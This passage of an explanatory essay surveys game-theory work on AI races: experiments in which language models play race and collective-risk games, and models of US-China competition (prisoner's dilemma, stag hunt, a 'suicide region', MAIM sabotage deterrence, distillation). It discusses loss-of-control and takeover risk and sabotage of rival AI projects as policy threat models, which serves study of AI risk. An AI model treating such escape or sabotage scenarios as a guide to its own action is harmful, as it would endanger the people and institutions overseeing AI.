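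An extreme policy isn't necessarily bad, either. For two copies that always make the same move, Unsafe has a slightly higher payoff at 10% and Safe has a far higher one at 90%, so Claude Opus 5 chose the better option each time. This doesn't show that it calculated the payoffs, or that it would keep choosing Safe against a rival who might take advantage of it.

To see what the players responded to, Pham and colleagues trained one program for each model, and one for people, to predict a player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, although these predictions were only slightly better than guessing. It carried 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and between 4% and 15% for the other two Gemini models and the two GPT models. The weights don't show whether a model copied its rival or did the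 opposite.

Claude Opus 5's figure of 43% is misleadingly high because the model played only against a copy of itself. Both copies made nearly the same choices at a given risk level, so the rival's last move mainly revealed the risk level. Claude Sonnet 5 also played only against itself, so its figure may be too high for the same reason.

Five of these models were tested with prompts that described the company's executive in different ways. Changing the description from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The rates in the table therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt and don't show a fixed attitude to risk.

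It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### Races with three to five companies

Fernández Domingos and Han tested people only in pairs. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose, although Gan's model of competing labs predicts more danger with more labs.

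GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe only about 55% of the time in two-company races. Its higher rate with three companies doesn't show that the third company caused the increase, because the larger races also used different prompts and payoffs, and there was no matching two-company version. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 per round with two companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. A tie for the prize gives each company 20 with five companies and 50 with two, so pulling ahead is more valuable in the larger race.

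With no description of the executive in the prompt, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4 nano, the difference was only three percentage points.

### When everyone shares the loss

In the race game, a setback ruins only the player who suffers it, and the rival doesn't win the prize by default. In Dai's button game, the careful developer surrendered because the other developer's gamble could ruin both of them. Players in the race game don't have that reason to give way. The game therefore tests reckless competition for a prize, but not how competitors behave when one of them could cause a disaster for all.

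In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) describe a game in which six players try to avoid a shared loss. Each player starts with 40 euros and pays 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 euros, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known chance that all six lose everything. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, report that half of the human groups reached the target when that chance was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

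Players still compete within the group, because whoever pays least ends up with the most. Suppose the chance of loss is 90%. If everyone pays 20, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If one player pays nothing while the others still pay 20, the group misses the target. The player who paid nothing then expects to keep 4, which is twice what each of the others expects to keep but a fifth of what that player would have kept by paying.

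Huynh and colleagues gave this game to five language models, starting with groups of six copies of the same model. Four of the models paid about 20 per player whether the chance of loss was 10% or 100%, although the group would do better if nobody paid when the chance was below 50%. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered made most of them pay much less when there was no risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at a 10% risk to paying its full share at 90%.

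Another model, Qwen3-235B, usually paid 2 euros in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always missed the target. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but when Qwen replaced one of the six, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. With a 90% chance of loss, a player who makes the group fail by keeping the last 2 euros ends with an average of 2.2 euros instead of 20, while the others average 2.

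Qwen tended to finish slightly ahead of the other players in its group, so its strategy could spread by imitation. Huynh and colleagues used the results to calculate what would happen if agents tended to copy those who earned more. In a population of six, all playing in the same group, Qwen's strategy became the most common. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 playing in randomly mixed groups, Gemini's strategy of paying exactly its share became the most common at 50% and 90% risk.

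In the larger population, agents could also copy members of groups that had succeeded. Developers who all face the same AI catastrophe are more like the population of six, because they have no other group to copy.

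## The United States and China

Countries that race to build powerful AI compete for military power as well as money, and military power matters mainly in comparison with a rival's. If one country builds an impenetrable missile defense, the other's missiles become useless, even though the missiles themselves haven't changed. Two governments that cared only about which of them was stronger would be in a zero-sum contest.

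Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 essay that reportedly influenced US policymakers. He wrote that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage," and he thought the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead of China.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces this view to four assumptions. The first is that AGI, meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate the world completely. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that rivals are already racing or soon will be.

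Even if all four are true, the contest isn't zero-sum. Both countries could lose control of AI or fight a nuclear war over it, and both would prefer that nobody built it.

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, but saw it as another reason to race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead for safety work and then oversee an international safety agreement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) answer that this would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepted American terms or lost a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and his coauthors see little sign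 that the Trump administration does.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its critics

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, giving country A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
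|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies that it isn't zero-sum and that both countries could gain from an agreement.

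Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue for changing three of the payoffs, one at a time.

| | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reply if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Either | Hold back |
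| Best reply if the rival races | Race | Race | Race | Race |

The argument for assigning a lower payoff when both countries race is that an AI escaping control is only one of the dangers. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, a country that expected to lose could start a war, or people could gradually hand over control to AI. Making AI obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent these, and the laws and treaties that might help take time. Racing also undermines safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability, and tests that reveal a danger help little if a country won't stop.

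A country gains less from racing alone if winning might not let it dominate its rival. Domination might require being many steps ahead, and the rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the country's AI or sabotaging its data centers. AI that rapidly improved itself could create a large lead, but it would also be harder to control, so perhaps no country would hold the advantage.

Finally, they raise the payoff when neither country races, because the two could then cooperate on safety research and on checking that each keeps its promises. The game is then a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each country does best by cooperating, as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that if superintelligence is decisive enough to be worth racing for, then racing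 risks a war between great powers, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy.

If the table left out the benefits of cooperation, a country would never do worse by racing, and it would do better by racing if its rival raced. Two countries that went slowly without cooperating might not gain enough to change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone only because domination is uncertain, but several of the dangers they list would also threaten a country that raced alone. Counting those dangers would take that payoff below 3, which would make holding back the best reply to a rival that holds back, even without the benefits of cooperation.

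With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes. If the rival is certain to race, racing has the higher payoff. They don't endorse racing even then, partly because extinction might be much worse than losing. If a country would rather lose than have both sides race, it should give way to a rival that is certain to race, as the careful developer does in Dai's button game.

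They also doubt that any rival is certain to race, and warn that a country could provoke the race it fears. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw little public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They noted that the United States had allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which a country fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do.

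Public behavior is weak evidence, however, because a country that was racing would have reason to hide it. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and is determined to erase the American advantage in computing power.

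### How much danger it takes to change the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate when danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game where restraint can last. In their model, two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or accelerate. Exactly one reaches AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

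A country whose rival is careful gains (1/2 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, but it also loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2 before subtracting c.

| | Payoff with a shared cost of 1 | Payoff with a shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| A country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

Without the shared cost, the two countries' payoffs would add up to 12 in every outcome, so the contest would be constant-sum. If the cost is 1, both would gain from an agreement, but each still does better by accelerating. If the cost is 3, careful development is the best reply to a careful rival, but accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

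The model also assumes that both countries see the danger the same way. If one thought the cost was 1, it would accelerate whatever its rival did. The other would then do better to accelerate too, even if it thought the cost was 3.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any of them. If AGI is probably a long way off, each country can restrain the other by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, provided that in the meantime both are better off when both are careful than when both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country for accelerating, so the threat becomes weaker.

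*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses the threshold for pausing in terms of q, the chance that the first superintelligence escapes control and causes doom. Suppose winning is worth W, doom is worth −H, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0. A country that builds while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qH, so it should pause too if q is greater than W/(W + H). The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

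The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because neither country can lose to the other if both pause. According to the essay, fear of losing therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does affect how much a country has to trust its rival. Suppose q is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each country has an even chance of winning if both build.

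| How bad losing is | How likely the rival must be to pause before a country should |
|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | 44% |
| Five times as bad | 71% |
| As bad as doom | 80% |

Some officials might be close to the bottom row. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Leaders may also want to win for personal reasons. A commenter on the essay pointed out that superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

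### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater disaster need not deter anyone. Two countries each have an AI that they could deploy at a cost of I. It works with probability π and is then worth V, all of which goes to the country that deploys first. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each country D. On average, the two get:

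- country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- its rival: −(1 − π)D

Deploying first is therefore better by πV − I. The disaster costs both countries the same, so D drops out.

Suppose that V is 50, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200. A country expects to lose 10 if it deploys first and 40 if its rival does. If the disaster is twice as bad, these losses rise to 50 and 80, so going first is still better by 30.

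Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the range of values at which countries deploy despite expecting a loss. In the example, it runs from a V of 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the upper end to 112.5, because an AI must be worth more to justify the risk. The lower end, where countries start racing to deploy, stays the same.

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one country waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 10. A country that trusted its rival to wait should therefore wait too. Inside the suicide region, it is stable for both countries to deploy and also for both to wait, just as racing and pacing are both stable for Fudenberg and Koh's firms at moderate levels of danger.

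The shared cost also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model when the rival accelerates. A country then gains 2 by accelerating too, whether that cost is 1 or 3. The cost matters only when the rival is careful. According to Tan, the models differ because theirs covers the choice before a race begins, while his takes the rival's acceleration as the default. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a country can still expect its rival to hold back than about how countries respond to danger.

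Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster that alarmed both governments would not slow the race unless it led them to change the payoffs. In Abraham and colleagues' example, such a disaster could raise the perceived cost from 1 to 3 and make an agreement possible.

The cancellation also requires both countries' AIs to be equally dangerous. Suppose a country thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. Letting the rival go first then raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. With D at 200, this makes going first worth 40 more to the country, and a worse disaster would add more. Each country can believe that its own AI is the safer one. But if a country thought its rival's AI was safer, a worse disaster would strengthen the case for waiting.

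One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the country that deploys second receives a fraction S of the value, the advantage of going first is only (1 − 2S)πV − I, which in the example falls to zero when S is 37.5%. Another remedy is to impose a penalty on whoever deploys an unsafe AI, but not on its rival. The penalty would have to be 2D to make countries as cautious as would be best for the two together, and Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global ruin.

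### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a way for countries to restrain each other without trust, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists steps such a conflict could go through, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

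The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma. If a country gets nothing when its rival wrecks its project, then with the original payoffs, racing alone beats mutual restraint only if the project has more than a 75% chance of surviving. The threat is also easier to believe than a small group's threat to destroy everything, because a country that fears domination may want to wreck its rival's project anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

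The main objection, made by Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows about it and can retaliate afterward, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, based on an estimate of how far its rival's research has got. A key assumption, according to *Refining MAIM* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that rivals can detect AI progress at some level and stop it in time to prevent AI smarter than humans.

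Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why this might not hold. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let countries make progress without huge data centers, so sabotage may only delay them. AI might also make projects so hard to hack that rivals could stop them only with missiles. A country could then risk nuclear war by firing at a data center where it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system.

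Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A country that fears domination has a strong motive to attack, but it still needs to know where to aim and how much time is left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of attack might still give researchers more time to work on safety, but they leave open whether countries should rely on it.

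### Copying a rival's AI

A country can also catch up by copying its rival's AI. One way is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AI developers had already been accused of distilling a competitor's model when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote their paper, and in 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of it. Some American companies also benefit from Chinese work by using Chinese models that anyone can download.

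Theft could transfer even more. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies generally reached only the second or third of five security levels. Keeping out a determined effort by a powerful state requires the fifth.

When one country copies another's model, the original developer still has it, so the total amount of AI capability is not fixed, unlike the number of galaxies that settlers can reach. But copying reduces the advantage of building the model first. In Tan's example, a country would gain nothing by deploying first if its rival could copy enough to get 37.5% of the value. In Abraham and colleagues' example, if copying reduced the leader's payoff from 10 to 8 and raised the follower's from 2 to 4, a country would gain only 1 instead of 2 by accelerating against a careful rival. A smaller shared danger would then be enough to make restraint possible.

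Copying could also make the race more dangerous. It helps a follower reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and a leader who wants to prevent copying may become more secretive, which makes an agreement harder to verify. Copying does little to reduce the benefit of winning if a lead of a few months is decisive and copying takes longer than that.

Sharing safety research can make both the United States and China safer without giving either an advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

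Christiano used "strategy stealing" to mean copying a rival's way of gaining influence, not copying its models. If the United States gains influence by building data centers, selling AI services and investing the profits, China can do the same with its own chips and customers, without seeing an American model.

Having the same model doesn't guarantee equal influence. Goldstein attributes the American lead mainly to computing power, and a country with half as many chips can run only about half as many copies of a model. But distillation could raise a country's share of influence above its starting share of resources, because the country benefits from research that its rival paid for. The strategy-stealing assumption predicts only that a country can keep the share it started with.
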